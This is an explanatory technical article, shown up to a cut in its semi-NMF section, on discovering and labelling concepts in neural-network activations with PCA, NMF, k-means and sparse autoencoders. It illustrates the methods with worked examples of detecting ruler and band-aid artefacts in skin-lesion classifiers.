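# Finding concepts in a neural network by factorising its activations, and labelling what is found

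## Concepts, directions and artefacts in a network's activations

Concept discovery by factorisation is a way of finding out what a trained neural network represents without specifying in advance what to look for. An analyst runs many inputs through the network, records the numbers that one of its layers produces, arranges them in a large table and splits that table mathematically into a smaller set of recurring patterns. Each pattern is a candidate for something a person could name, such as fur, a wheel or a ruler lying beside a mole. Somebody has to name the patterns afterwards. Researchers use the technique out of general curiosity about networks and, more practically, to check whether a network has come to depend on something in its training data that is unrelated to its task.

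### Activations

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. For one input, a layer of p neurons produces a list of p activations, which can be treated as a point in a p-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Inputs that are similar in ways the network has learned to detect tend to be close together in this space.

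Networks for images usually have more structure than this, because they apply the same detectors at every position in the picture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) therefore describes a layer as a cube of activations, with two axes for position and a third for the detectors, or channels. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) treats the same cube as a grid of patches. Each cell corresponds to a region of the photograph, and the numbers in that cell, often 256 or 512 in a deep layer, form a vector that describes the region. One photograph therefore contributes many points to activation space. In a language model, the equivalent of a patch is a token, which is a word or a fragment of one.

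### Why a direction and not a neuron

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. Examples include "a dog" and "the colour red". A regularity that a network uses but people have no word for might also be a concept.

Some neurons roughly indicate one concept, as a neuron would if it were active whenever a ruler appeared and silent otherwise. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, cite a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Pahde,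 Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe the opposite problem, redundancy, in which several neurons respond to the same concept and no single one represents it.

A calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows how ordinary training can produce a neuron with two meanings. Suppose four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each determines a different next word. The network has one neuron to tell them apart, which is either on or off. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three words. Its average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is then ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron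 with two meanings.

A direction is the more general alternative. It is a list of p weights, one per neuron, which one can picture as an arrow in activation space. To measure how strongly an input expresses the direction, one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

score = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₚaₚ

In an invented layer with three neurons, suppose the "ruler" direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). A patch with activations (5, 2, 10) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. A patch with activations (1, 9, 0) scores only 0.6, because its most active neuron has a weight of 0. A single neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0, so directions can represent any concept that single neurons can.

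The linear representation hypothesis holds that directions in a network's activation space capture concepts. The superposition hypothesis adds that a layer encodes many more features than it has neurons. A space of p dimensions has room for only p directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, and a network could use these with a little interference between features. Each neuron would then contribute to many directions, which would make it polysemantic.

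Both hypotheses are working assumptions. Barez and colleagues regard the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Their counterexamples include concepts that seem to need a curved surface or several interacting subspaces. They also warn against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons. The neuron in the calculation with four features, for example, has two meanings although nothing is in superposition. Finding one direction that tracks a concept also does not show that the network represents the concept only in that direction.

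### Artefacts and spurious features

The standard example of a concept that people urgently want to find comes from dermatology. Researchers train networks to recognise melanoma from dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin, but these photographs also show many other things. *DermArtifactDB*, a set of annotations for public image collections, distinguishes seven kinds of artefact: hair, dark corners, gel borders, gel bubbles, ruler markings, ink markings and coloured adhesive patches.

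Rulers are a problem because they don't appear at random. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that clinicians place them beside lesions that worry them, so rulers correlate with malignancy whatever the lesion looks like. Pahde and colleagues note that band-aids occur mostly alongside benign lesions, and that a network can learn to treat a band-aid as a sign of health.

An artefact is a feature of the data that is irrelevant to the task but correlates with the correct answer because of how people collected the data. Besides objects lying on the skin, Pahde and colleagues include slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners, which have no specific location in the image, and marks that a dermatologist draws on the skin, which have medical meaning but no causal effect on the diagnosis. Some artefacts also overlap with legitimate evidence. For instance, the colours that indicate a suspicious lesion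 may share their representation with natural variation in skin tone.

Artefacts can matter even when they are rare. ISIC 2019, a common training set for skin-lesion classifiers, contains 25,331 images. *ICON decomposition* (2026) counts annotated band-aids in 184 of them (about 0.7 per cent) and annotated rulers in 260 (about 1 per cent). *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) nonetheless lists rulers among the elements of these images that models may wrongly associate with particular types of lesion.

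An artefact is a property of the data, and a network trained on the data might not use it. It becomes a spurious feature only when the network uses it to make predictions, and establishing that takes evidence about the network. *S²COPE* (2026) provides some, using an ISIC collection in which coloured patches accompany benign lesions. The experimenters took malignant images that a classifier had identified correctly and inserted a patch into each. The classifier then got 74.9 per cent of them wrong. After the experimenters filtered out most of the patch images and retrained the classifier, it still got 59.9 per cent wrong. Either the few remaining patches were enough for it to learn the association, or the inserted patch itself causes some of the errors. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* describes a study in which skin markings caused the opposite error,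 raising the networks' melanoma scores and producing false alarms on harmless moles.

Ordinary testing tends to miss this reliance on the ruler. If the test images come from the same clinics as the training images, the ruler is an equally good clue in both, and accuracy looks excellent. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* calls such a model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner. The model starts to fail when it is used at a hospital with different practices. This is why researchers look inside the network for a direction that represents the ruler.

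### Two ways to obtain a direction

Finding a concept's direction is fairly simple with labelled examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect pictures that show a concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random pictures, and record the network's activations for both sets at a chosen layer. They then fit a linear classifier, which separates the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV). The examples need not come from the network's training data, and for some concepts the team use about 30 pictures from a search engine. They can then measure how the network's score for "zebra" changes as the activations move slightly along the vector.

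Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random sets, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep only concepts that give consistent results. A CAV can also differ from the direction along which the concept itself varies, because the classifier is trained to separate the two sets and other regularities in the data affect the boundary between them. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend a variant, the Pattern-CAV, that estimates the concept's own direction.

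The larger limitation is that someone has to think of the concept first. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object that such methods can only answer queries, not discover concepts, and that the list of possible queries is endless. Their own results include a concept that many analysts seem unlikely to have thought of testing. For a standard image classifier, players' jerseys were the most important concept for the class "basketball", ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training images they checked, 48 contained a jersey.

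The other route starts from activations with no concept labels at all. The analyst stacks the activation vectors of many inputs into one table, the activation matrix, and factorises it, using principal component analysis, non-negative matrix factorisation or a relative of these, into a set of directions and a record of how strongly each input expresses each of them. A direction together with its record is a component. It can do the same work as a CAV, since it is an arrow in the same space, but it arrives anonymous. Its label, the word or phrase that says what it stands for, comes later, from whoever studies the inputs that express it most. (A component's label has nothing to do with a class label, which is the correct answer for an input, such as "melanoma".)

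Pahde and colleagues identify two drawbacks of this second route for finding an artefact. Nobody has to label concepts beforehand, but a person must still inspect the directions to determine which of them, if any, represents the artefact. There may also be no such direction, because factorisation groups activations by their statistics, with no guidance about what matters.

The time needed for inspection grows predictably with the number of components, since each has its own set of pictures to study. The lack of a guarantee that a concept will get its own component is a harder problem, because an analyst may not notice when one is missing. If none of the components shows a ruler, the analyst cannot tell whether the network ignores rulers or the factorisation has blended them into something else, which is a real possibility for an artefact that appears in one image out of a hundred. Fitting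 a CAV avoids this uncertainty, but only for an analyst who already suspects rulers and has pictures of them. The two methods can be combined, because a few suspicious images, however found, are enough to fit a rough CAV. Pahde and colleagues use such a vector to rank the rest of a dataset so that annotators see the most likely cases first.

### From single neurons to sparse autoencoders

Barez and colleagues trace the practice of factorising activations to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis to the internal states of a small recurrent network as it read sentences word by word. According to Schwalbe's *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), computer vision researchers began with individual neurons and filters, matched them to predefined concepts in 2017, and soon afterwards moved to vectors that combine many filters, including the concept activation vector (CAV).

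Unsupervised methods followed almost immediately. In March 2018 *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used non-negative matrix factorisation to condense the thousands of activations behind a single picture into a few groups, which the analyst had to recompute for every picture. A few months later Collins and colleagues stacked the patches of several pictures into one matrix, so that a component could mark the same kind of thing, such as an elephant's legs, wherever it appeared. In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues introduced ACE, which cuts the images of a class into segments, passes each segment through the network and clusters those with similar activations. Each cluster is a candidate concept. Schwalbe credits ACE with being the first unsupervised method to treat concepts as spread over many neurons, although the two factorisation papers of the previous year have a better claim. Clustering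 and factorisation are closely related, and by 2021 another group had described k-means, the usual clustering algorithm, as a special case of matrix factorisation.

Since 2023, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have received much of the attention. An SAE is a small network, trained only on another network's activations, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary of directions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons. They describe the underlying decomposition as a familiar kind of linear matrix factorisation. It differs from older methods in the size of the dictionary and the requirement that only a few entries be active at a time.

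*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) appeared within weeks of their paper. By October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues had surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). Like any other components, an SAE's features come without labels, and there are many more of them to label.

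### The order of the work

The steps are much the same for every method. The analyst chooses a layer and a set of inputs, builds the activation matrix, and factorises it after choosing a method and the number of components. Before anyone spends hours looking at images, it is worth asking whether the artefact is frequent and distinct enough to have its own component. A person then starts labelling the components by hand, studying the inputs that express each one most strongly. If there are too many components for that, the analyst can rank them so that the suspicious ones come first, use a few known examples of the artefact to narrow the search, or have a language model draft the labels. A label such as "ruler" is still only a hypothesis, so the last step is to test it by checking that the component responds to rulers in new images and that altering the component changes the network's diagnosis.

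## Building the activation matrix

Factorisation can only find patterns that are present in the activation matrix. Before running it, the analyst must choose which layer to record, which inputs to pass through the network, what part of an input becomes a row, and how to rescale the numbers. A poor choice rarely produces an error message, so the analyst usually notices it only later, when the components are ones that nobody can name or that reflect how the data was prepared.

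The matrix A has n rows, one for each input or part of an input, and p columns, one for each neuron or channel of the layer.

### The layer

Early layers of an image network respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, and later layers to parts of objects and whole objects. Analysts looking for concepts they can name therefore tend to choose a late layer. Collins and colleagues applied their method, Deep Feature Factorization, to the deepest convolutional layer of an image classifier and obtained components for the head, torso and limbs of animals.

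A drawback of late layers is that they blend concepts that were distinct halfway through the network. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method that factorises the activations of image crops, calls this amalgamation. A classifier has to separate its classes by the final layer, and on the usual account it does so by gradually merging the activations of images from the same class. In a melanoma classifier, "ruler" and "irregular border" could merge into a single direction that means little more than "melanoma". Amalgamation shows up as a component whose top-activating examples (the inputs with the largest coefficients) have nothing visible in common except their class.

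When a component is puzzling, Fel and colleagues take the 10 per cent of crops with the largest coefficients for it, record their activations at an earlier layer, and factorise those activations. This splits the component into sub-concepts, which most participants in their experiments thought fitted the images better.

A layer can also be too early. Its components then tend to correspond to simple visual properties, such as thin dark lines, so the tick marks of a ruler might share a component with body hair.

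For skin lesions, there is some evidence for using a layer slightly before the end of the network. Pahde and colleagues examined a melanoma classifier after the third of its four main blocks. They clustered relevance scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributed to the diagnosis, and one cluster consisted of images with rulers. When they clustered heat maps of the input pixels instead, the same images were scattered across the plot. The study used clustering rather than factorisation, and the result comes from a single network, but it makes the second-to-last block a reasonable place to start.

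Language models don't follow the same pattern. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, measured how much more strongly each component matched sentences about its supposed concept than neutral sentences. In two of their three models, the first layer had comparatively high scores. Shafran and colleagues suggest that early activations are easier to decompose because they have passed through fewer attention layers, which mix information between tokens.

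Analysts often choose layers informally. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) chose their layers for concept discovery by "subjective qualitative assessment". Trying two or three layers and comparing the components is probably the best that most analysts can do.

### The inputs

If the inputs come from many classes, the largest differences between their activations may be differences between the classes, and in that case the components will be things like "truck" and "zebra". Pahde and colleagues wanted to find the different strategies by which the network arrives at one diagnosis, so they analysed only melanoma images. A mixed sample makes more sense for finding concepts that several classes share. In HU-MCD, the method from *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025), the user chooses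 whether to supply one class or the entire training set.

"One class" can mean the images that truly belong to the class or those the network assigns to it. Fel and colleagues choose the latter because the aim is to understand the network, not the people who labelled the data. If they kept only correctly classified images, they might miss biases and failures. For example, a harmless mole that the network classifies as melanoma because of a ruler in the photo is in the "predicted melanoma" set but not in the "true melanoma" set. The opposite error, a melanoma classified as benign because of a band-aid, is only in the "predicted benign" set, so a full audit needs a matrix for each predicted class. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applies the same idea to models that describe images in words, with rows that come from images for which the model predicts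 a particular word.

The images can come from the training data or from a held-out set. Training images contain the artefact in the proportions the network learned from, and there are usually more of them. CRAFT's published examples use the training set. Held-out images show how the network treats cases it was not trained on, but a set from a hospital that never uses rulers cannot produce a ruler component, even if the network depends heavily on rulers. With training images, it is still wise to set some aside so that the analyst has fresh images for testing the components found.

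A small set of images can be enough to find common concepts. Collins and colleagues found coherent parts in only five pictures, although those pictures all showed the same subject. The number of images matters more for rare artefacts. For example, a random sample of 500 images from ISIC 2019 would contain only about five with annotated rulers.

### The rows

There are several ways to turn an image's grid of activation vectors into rows. Deep Feature Factorization makes every position a row. If n images each have a grid of height h and width w, with c channels, the matrix has n·h·w rows and c columns. The last block of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, produces a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels for a standard image. With 500 images, the size is

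(500 × 7 × 7) × 2,048 = 24,500 × 2,048

or about 50 million numbers, which take up 200 megabytes at four bytes each. One block earlier the grid is 14 × 14 with 1,024 channels, so the same images give 98,000 rows and twice as many numbers. An ordinary computer can handle either.

Collins and colleagues call this matrix a "bag of features" because shuffling its rows would not change the factorisation. Each component has one coefficient per row, so an analyst who has kept track of where each row came from can arrange the component's 24,500 coefficients into 500 grids of 7 × 7, one per photograph. Enlarging each grid to the size of its photograph gives a heat map of where the component is strong. The heat maps are coarse because each cell corresponds to a step of 32 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Using an earlier layer makes them sharper.

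Alternatively, the analyst can pool each grid into a single row by taking the average or the maximum of every channel. Both lose the location, and averaging also weakens the signal from anything small. Suppose a channel has an activation of 14 at the seven positions that a ruler covers and 0 at the other 42. The average is 2, while the maximum is 14. Pahde and colleagues used the maximum. Averaging does not weaken an artefact that affects the whole picture equally, such as a colour shift from a particular scanner.

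In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues cut random crops from each image, enlarge each crop to the size the network expects, and average its activations into one row of the matrix. A small object fills more of a crop than of the full image, so averaging dilutes it less. Modern networks are also often trained on crops, so these inputs resemble their training data. The coefficients no longer give a heat map directly, so locating a concept within an image requires an additional attribution step.

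Fel and colleagues criticise an earlier method, which worked on whole feature maps, for treating grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as two concepts. This objection has limited force against Deep Feature Factorization. The order of the rows doesn't affect the factorisation, so the method would separate the two patches of grass only if the network's activations for them differed.

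Segments are meant to follow the boundaries of objects, which random crops ignore. ACE, the clustering method from 2019, filled the area around each segment with a plain colour and resized the result. Fel and colleagues warn that the fill can bias the explanation. Grobrügge and colleagues add that many fill colours are not neutral to a network and that resizing discards information about scale (CRAFT's resized crops lose it too). If a component's top-activating examples share an outline or a large area of fill, and little else, that is a sign that the fill has biased the result.

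HU-MCD avoids the fill. It uses a general segmentation model, Segment Anything, to divide each image into regions, and keeps those that cover at least 1 per cent of the picture. It then passes the image and each region's mask through the network together, discarding activations that depend only on the area outside the mask. The first layer still receives a narrow band around the region, to preserve the shape of small objects. For regions larger than a quarter of the image, the method shrinks the mask slightly so that a background with a hole in it does not reveal the outline of the object. Segments suit rulers and band-aids, but are less suitable for single hairs, which may fall below the 1 per cent limit, and for colour shifts, which have no boundary.

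Text also requires a choice of what each row represents. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard et al., 2023) adapts CRAFT to text classifiers, with one row per excerpt. An excerpt can be a full text, a sentence of at least six words, or a clause, and the paper reports that this choice heavily affects the explanations. Whole reviews capture an overall mood, while sentences give simpler, more structured concepts. The paper rules out excerpts of one or two words because their meaning is usually too unfocused to explain anything.

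Shafran and colleagues nevertheless use single tokens as rows (columns in their notation, which transposes the matrix). They obtained a component for the word "resonate", but also one for historical documentation, whose top-activating examples mention stone carvings and dusty archives. The two positions are compatible because Jourdan and colleagues pass each excerpt through the network on its own, whereas a token's activations in running text contain information about the words before it.

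### Signs and centring

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires a matrix without negative numbers. Many image networks produce one automatically because they use the ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero, but most language models do not. Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU to the part of their network that makes the final classification and then fine-tuned the network, an approach unsuitable for auditing a finished model. Another option is to apply ReLU to the recorded activations, as Mikriukov and colleagues do for NMF, but this discards information wherever the activations were negative, so (3, −4) and (3, 0) become the same row. Barez and colleagues warn that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activation space. They note that most work has instead moved to semi-NMF, in which only the coefficients must be non-negative.

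Centring, the standard step for principal component analysis (PCA), subtracts each column's average from that column. Without it, the first component mostly points towards the average activation, which describes what all the rows have in common. Centring makes many entries negative, so it cannot be combined with NMF. It can also hide an artefact. If every image in the sample had the same dark border and each image were a single pooled row, the border would contribute almost nothing to the variation between rows, so PCA would probably miss it. With one row per position, PCA could still detect the border, because it covers only some positions and so makes the rows differ.

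### A few enormous activations

PCA finds directions with high variance, so a few extreme values can dominate the result. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is massive activations, very large values in a few neurons at a few tokens, often the first one in the text. They help the model direct its attention but have little to do with the content of the text.

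Dropping the first token before building the matrix solves the problem in some models and not in others. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along the first principal component for different sets of tokens:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
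| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The share also depends on the layer. In the small model Pythia-160M, it was 5 per cent at the input, about 93 per cent in layers 3 to 5, and 6 per cent after the final normalisation.

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found the variance less concentrated. The largest single neuron held about 9 per cent of it on average, and the top five held about 19 per cent. These figures are for individual neurons, not directions, but the gap from the earlier measurements is still large. Differences in the models, layers and tokens probably explain part of it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also found that models differ. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B stayed below about 40. At depths with very large activations, one or two components explained 50 to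 90 per cent of the variance, whereas in models without such activations it took hundreds.

If one component explains nearly all the variance, an analyst should therefore suspect massive activations before concluding that the layer is simple. Suppose the first component holds 97 per cent of the variance and the others capture only a third of the remainder. The factorisation then explains 98 per cent of the variance but misses most of the content. In PCA the later components are still usable, because removing the first one leaves the rest unchanged. NMF and clustering do not guarantee this, and may use several components to fit a few extreme rows.

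One remedy is to remove rows whose activation vectors are unusually long. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed vectors more than five times as long as the median. This removed 0.8 per cent of the rows and reduced the first component's share from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. In a later layer, a cutoff of twenty times the median removed no rows and left the share at 75 per cent, so the share is worth measuring again after filtering. Scaling every row to the same length is another option, but it also erases the difference between a strong and a faint expression of a concept. Whitening gives all directions equal variance. It can help sparse autoencoders, but it is useless before PCA, which relies on differences in variance.

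Dropping rows will not help if a neuron is extreme in almost all of them. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) calls such neurons outlier dimensions and distinguishes them from massive activations, which occur only at specific tokens. Centring removes the constant part of such a neuron's activation, and clipping can limit the rest. *Latent Performance Profiling*, for example, clips the five most variable neurons at three standard deviations from their mean.

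Image models can have the same problem. In DINOv2, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), Delisle and Tan found 96.2 per cent of the variance between patches along one direction. Earlier work had traced such extreme values to background patches that these networks reuse for internal calculations. In a version of DINOv2 trained with registers, extra tokens that the network can use for these calculations instead, the share was 4 per cent. In a skin-lesion model without registers, the strongest component might therefore mark patches of blank skin. But the analyst should look at extreme rows before deleting them, because some could be the artefact.

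## Factorising the matrix and reading the two factors

Factorisation replaces the activation matrix A with two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ UVᵀ

The dictionary V has a row for each of the p neurons and a column for each of the k components. Each column is a direction in activation space. The coefficients U have a row for each of the n inputs and a column for each component, and they give the amount of each direction in each input. (The raised T means that V is turned on its side so that the sizes match.) For a single input with coefficients u₁ to uₖ, the formula works like a recipe:

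activations ≈ u₁ × (direction 1) + u₂ × (direction 2) + … + uₖ × (direction k)

The two factors usually contain far fewer numbers than the original matrix. With 25 components, the 24,500 × 2,048 matrix from 500 photographs is reduced from 50 million numbers to about 660,000. The approximation can only be good if the same few patterns recur in many rows, and those patterns are the candidate concepts.

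### One objective, several constraints

The methods for finding U and V have more in common than their names suggest. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that k-means clustering, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders all minimise the same quantity:

‖A − UVᵀ‖²

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm. To compute its square, one subtracts the reconstruction UVᵀ from A, squares every entry of the difference and adds up the squares. The methods differ only in what they allow U and V to be. Semi-NMF fits the same scheme:

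| Method | Constraint | How it describes an input |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | As a copy of one direction |
| PCA | The columns of V have length 1 and are at right angles | As a sum of directions, in positive or negative amounts |
| NMF | U and V contain no negative numbers | As a sum of non-negative ingredients |
| Semi-NMF | U contains no negative numbers | As a sum of directions that may themselves have negative weights |
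| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes U, and each row has only a few non-zero entries | As a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary |

The constraints matter because the objective alone doesn't determine the directions. One can blend the columns of V with one another, adjust U to compensate, and get exactly the same product. The constraints therefore decide which of many equally accurate dictionaries the analyst sees. PCA requires its directions to be orthogonal, but one could still rotate the whole set together, so PCA also requires the first direction to capture as much variance as possible, the second as much as possible of the remainder, and so on.

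A layer with three neurons is enough to show the consequences. Suppose that a lesion's texture produces activations in the proportions (2, 1, 0) and a ruler produces them in the proportions (0, 1, 2). Both concepts use the second neuron. The activation matrix has four rows:

| Image | Activations | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | Lesion texture |
| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | Lesion texture, twice as strong |
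| 3 | (2, 2, 2) | Lesion texture and a ruler |
| 4 | (0, 1, 2) | A ruler on plain skin |

With k = 2, the best k-means solution puts images 1 and 2 in one cluster and images 3 and 4 in the other. Each direction is the average of a cluster. The first, (3, 1.5, 0), has exactly the proportions of lesion texture. The second, (1, 1.5, 2), is a ruler plus half a unit of lesion texture, because image 3 contains both concepts but can belong to only one cluster. Fel and colleagues consider this the main limitation of k-means. But they also note that k-means replaces each input with the centre of a real group of activations, so its reconstructions stay close to what the network normally produces.

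### Principal component analysis

PCA begins by subtracting the average row, which here is μ = (2, 1.5, 1). The centred rows are (0, −0.5, −1), (2, 0.5, −1), (0, 0.5, 1) and (−2, −0.5, 1). Singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes the centred matrix exactly as a product of three matrices:

centred A = LΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the principal directions. Σ has the singular values on its diagonal, from largest to smallest, and is zero elsewhere. The columns of L have length 1, so they show how the inputs compare with one another but not how large the component is. Multiplying by Σ restores the size, which makes LΣ the table of coefficients. (Most textbooks write U instead of L, so their table of coefficients is UΣ.) To get k components, the analyst keeps the first k columns of V and of LΣ.

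The square of each singular value, divided by the sum of all the squares, is the share of the variance that the component explains. In the example the squares are 10.77 and 2.23, with a third of zero, so the two components explain 83 and 17 per cent. Their directions are

(0.85, 0.17, −0.50) and (0.34, 0.55, 0.76)

The ruler direction also matches neither component. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The ruler direction has a cosine of −0.37 with the first component and 0.93 with the second. PCA could not have found both concepts in any case, because it returns only directions at right angles to each other, and the two concept directions have a cosine of 0.2.

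The coefficients are also hard to interpret:

| Image | Ruler present | PCA component 1 | PCA component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.41 | −1.04 |
| 2 | No | 2.28 | 0.19 |
| 3 | Yes | −0.41 | 1.04 |
| 4 | Yes | −2.28 | −0.19 |

The first component contrasts strong lesion texture at one end with a bare ruler at the other. The second component looks more like the ruler, with a cosine of 0.93, but image 4, which contains only a ruler, scores lower on it than image 2, which contains no ruler. The first component does separate the images correctly, but with the ruler at its negative end. The sign is arbitrary, because reversing all the signs in a column of V and in the matching column of L leaves the product unchanged. Software may return either version, so an analyst has to look at both extremes of a PCA component.

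By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other factorisation of the same matrix with k components has a smaller squared error than PCA. This does not guarantee that the components are meaningful. In the example, we cannot use the error to choose between PCA's components and the two correct concepts, because both reconstruct all four images without error.

Because PCA allows subtraction, it can also reconstruct negative activations, which a neuron followed by a ReLU can never have. If the analyst keeps only the first component, for example, the reconstruction of image 2 is (3.94, 1.90, −0.14). Fel and colleagues warn that PCA can in this way produce activations unlike any the rest of the network has received. They also doubt that requiring components to be at right angles suits a deep layer when all the inputs come from one class, though they think the constraint may be useful for studying all classes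 together.

PCA is nonetheless convenient in two ways. The SVD has no random starting point, so it gives the same answer each time, apart from signs and ties between equal singular values. The components are also nested. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* that asking PCA for one more component adds a direction to those already found, whereas NMF recomputes all of them.

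SVD without centring gives different directions from PCA, although some papers use the two terms interchangeably. In the example, the first direction becomes (0.81, 0.53, 0.24), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the average row.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

NMF describes each input as a sum of ingredients, none of which can be negative. On the four images with k = 2, it recovers both concepts exactly:

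| Image | Coefficient of (2, 1, 0), texture | Coefficient of (0, 1, 2), ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

The second column now detects rulers, and image 3 is correctly represented as a lesion with a ruler beside it. The order of the components is arbitrary, and so is their scale, since doubling a direction and halving its coefficients leaves their product unchanged. Apart from that, this is the only exact solution with two components, as any other pair of directions that accounted for all four images would need a negative weight somewhere. The solution is unique because the example includes images that show each concept alone. NMF on real activations often has many solutions of similar quality.

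PCA could use a "texture minus ruler" direction because it allows subtraction. NMF does not, so one component cannot correct for an unwanted ingredient in another, and setting entries to zero is often the simplest way to avoid the resulting error. Fel and colleagues, who use NMF in CRAFT, expect this to make both factors sparse, so that each direction involves fewer neurons and each input uses fewer components.

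The price is a harder calculation. Finding the best NMF is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and the objective can have many local minima. But if one factor is fixed, finding the other is a non-negative least squares problem, which has no misleading local minima. The usual approach therefore alternates:

1. Choose k and fill U and V with non-negative starting values.
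2. Hold V fixed and find the non-negative U that minimises the error.
3. Hold U fixed and find the non-negative V that minimises the error.
4. Repeat the previous two steps until the error stops falling appreciably.

The error never rises, but the procedure may settle at a local minimum rather than the global one, so it is sensible to run it from several starting points.

Solvers differ in how they do the two middle steps. According to Fel and colleagues, the library scikit-learn uses block coordinate descent, which improves one block of numbers at a time, and starts from an approximate SVD. For CRAFT they wrote a solver based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps two copies of each factor, one that fits the data and one that stays non-negative, and gradually makes the copies match. It runs well on graphics processors and also produces quantities they need to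 draw heat maps.

Multiplicative updates are an older and simpler option. They do not solve each step completely but improve every entry a little:

U ← U ⊙ (AV) / (UVᵀV)

V ← V ⊙ (AᵀU) / (VUᵀU)

The multiplication (⊙) and division are both entry by entry. In the first rule, the numerator measures how well the actual activations match each direction, and the denominator measures how well the current reconstruction matches it. A coefficient grows if the reconstruction contains too little of its direction and shrinks if the reconstruction contains too much.

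Suppose the dictionary is correct and the current guess for image 1 is one unit of texture and one of ruler, or (1, 1). This gives a reconstruction of (2, 2, 2), whereas the actual activations are (2, 1, 0). The actual activations have dot products of 5 and 1 with the two directions, and the reconstruction has dot products of 6 and 6. The rule therefore multiplies the first entry of the guess by 5/6 and the second by 1/6, which gives (0.83, 0.17). A second round gives (0.96, 0.10), and further rounds approach the correct answer, (1, 0). No entry can become negative, because the rule only multiplies non-negative numbers. Multiplication also leaves an entry that starts at zero unchanged, so the starting values should be positive.

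### Semi-NMF

Semi-NMF, the usual choice for activations with negative values, allows negative entries in the dictionary but keeps the coefficients non-negative. A component can then lower the activations of some neurons and raise those of others, but components can still only be added.

Shafran and colleagues apply it to the neurons inside a language model's MLP blocks, the parts that process each token separately. Their algorithm repeats three operations. The first computes the best dictionary for the current coefficients, which takes a single formula because the dictionary has no sign constraint:

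V ← AᵀU(UᵀU + λI)⁻¹

This is ordinary least squares with an added term λI, where λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The term prevents numerical problems when two components have nearly identical coefficients. Given the correct coefficients for the four images and a λ close to zero, the method returns (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) at once.

The next operation updates the coefficients by a multiplicative rule that can handle negative numbers:

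U ← U ⊙ √( ([AV]₊ + U[VᵀV]₋) / ([AV]₋ + U[VᵀV]₊) )

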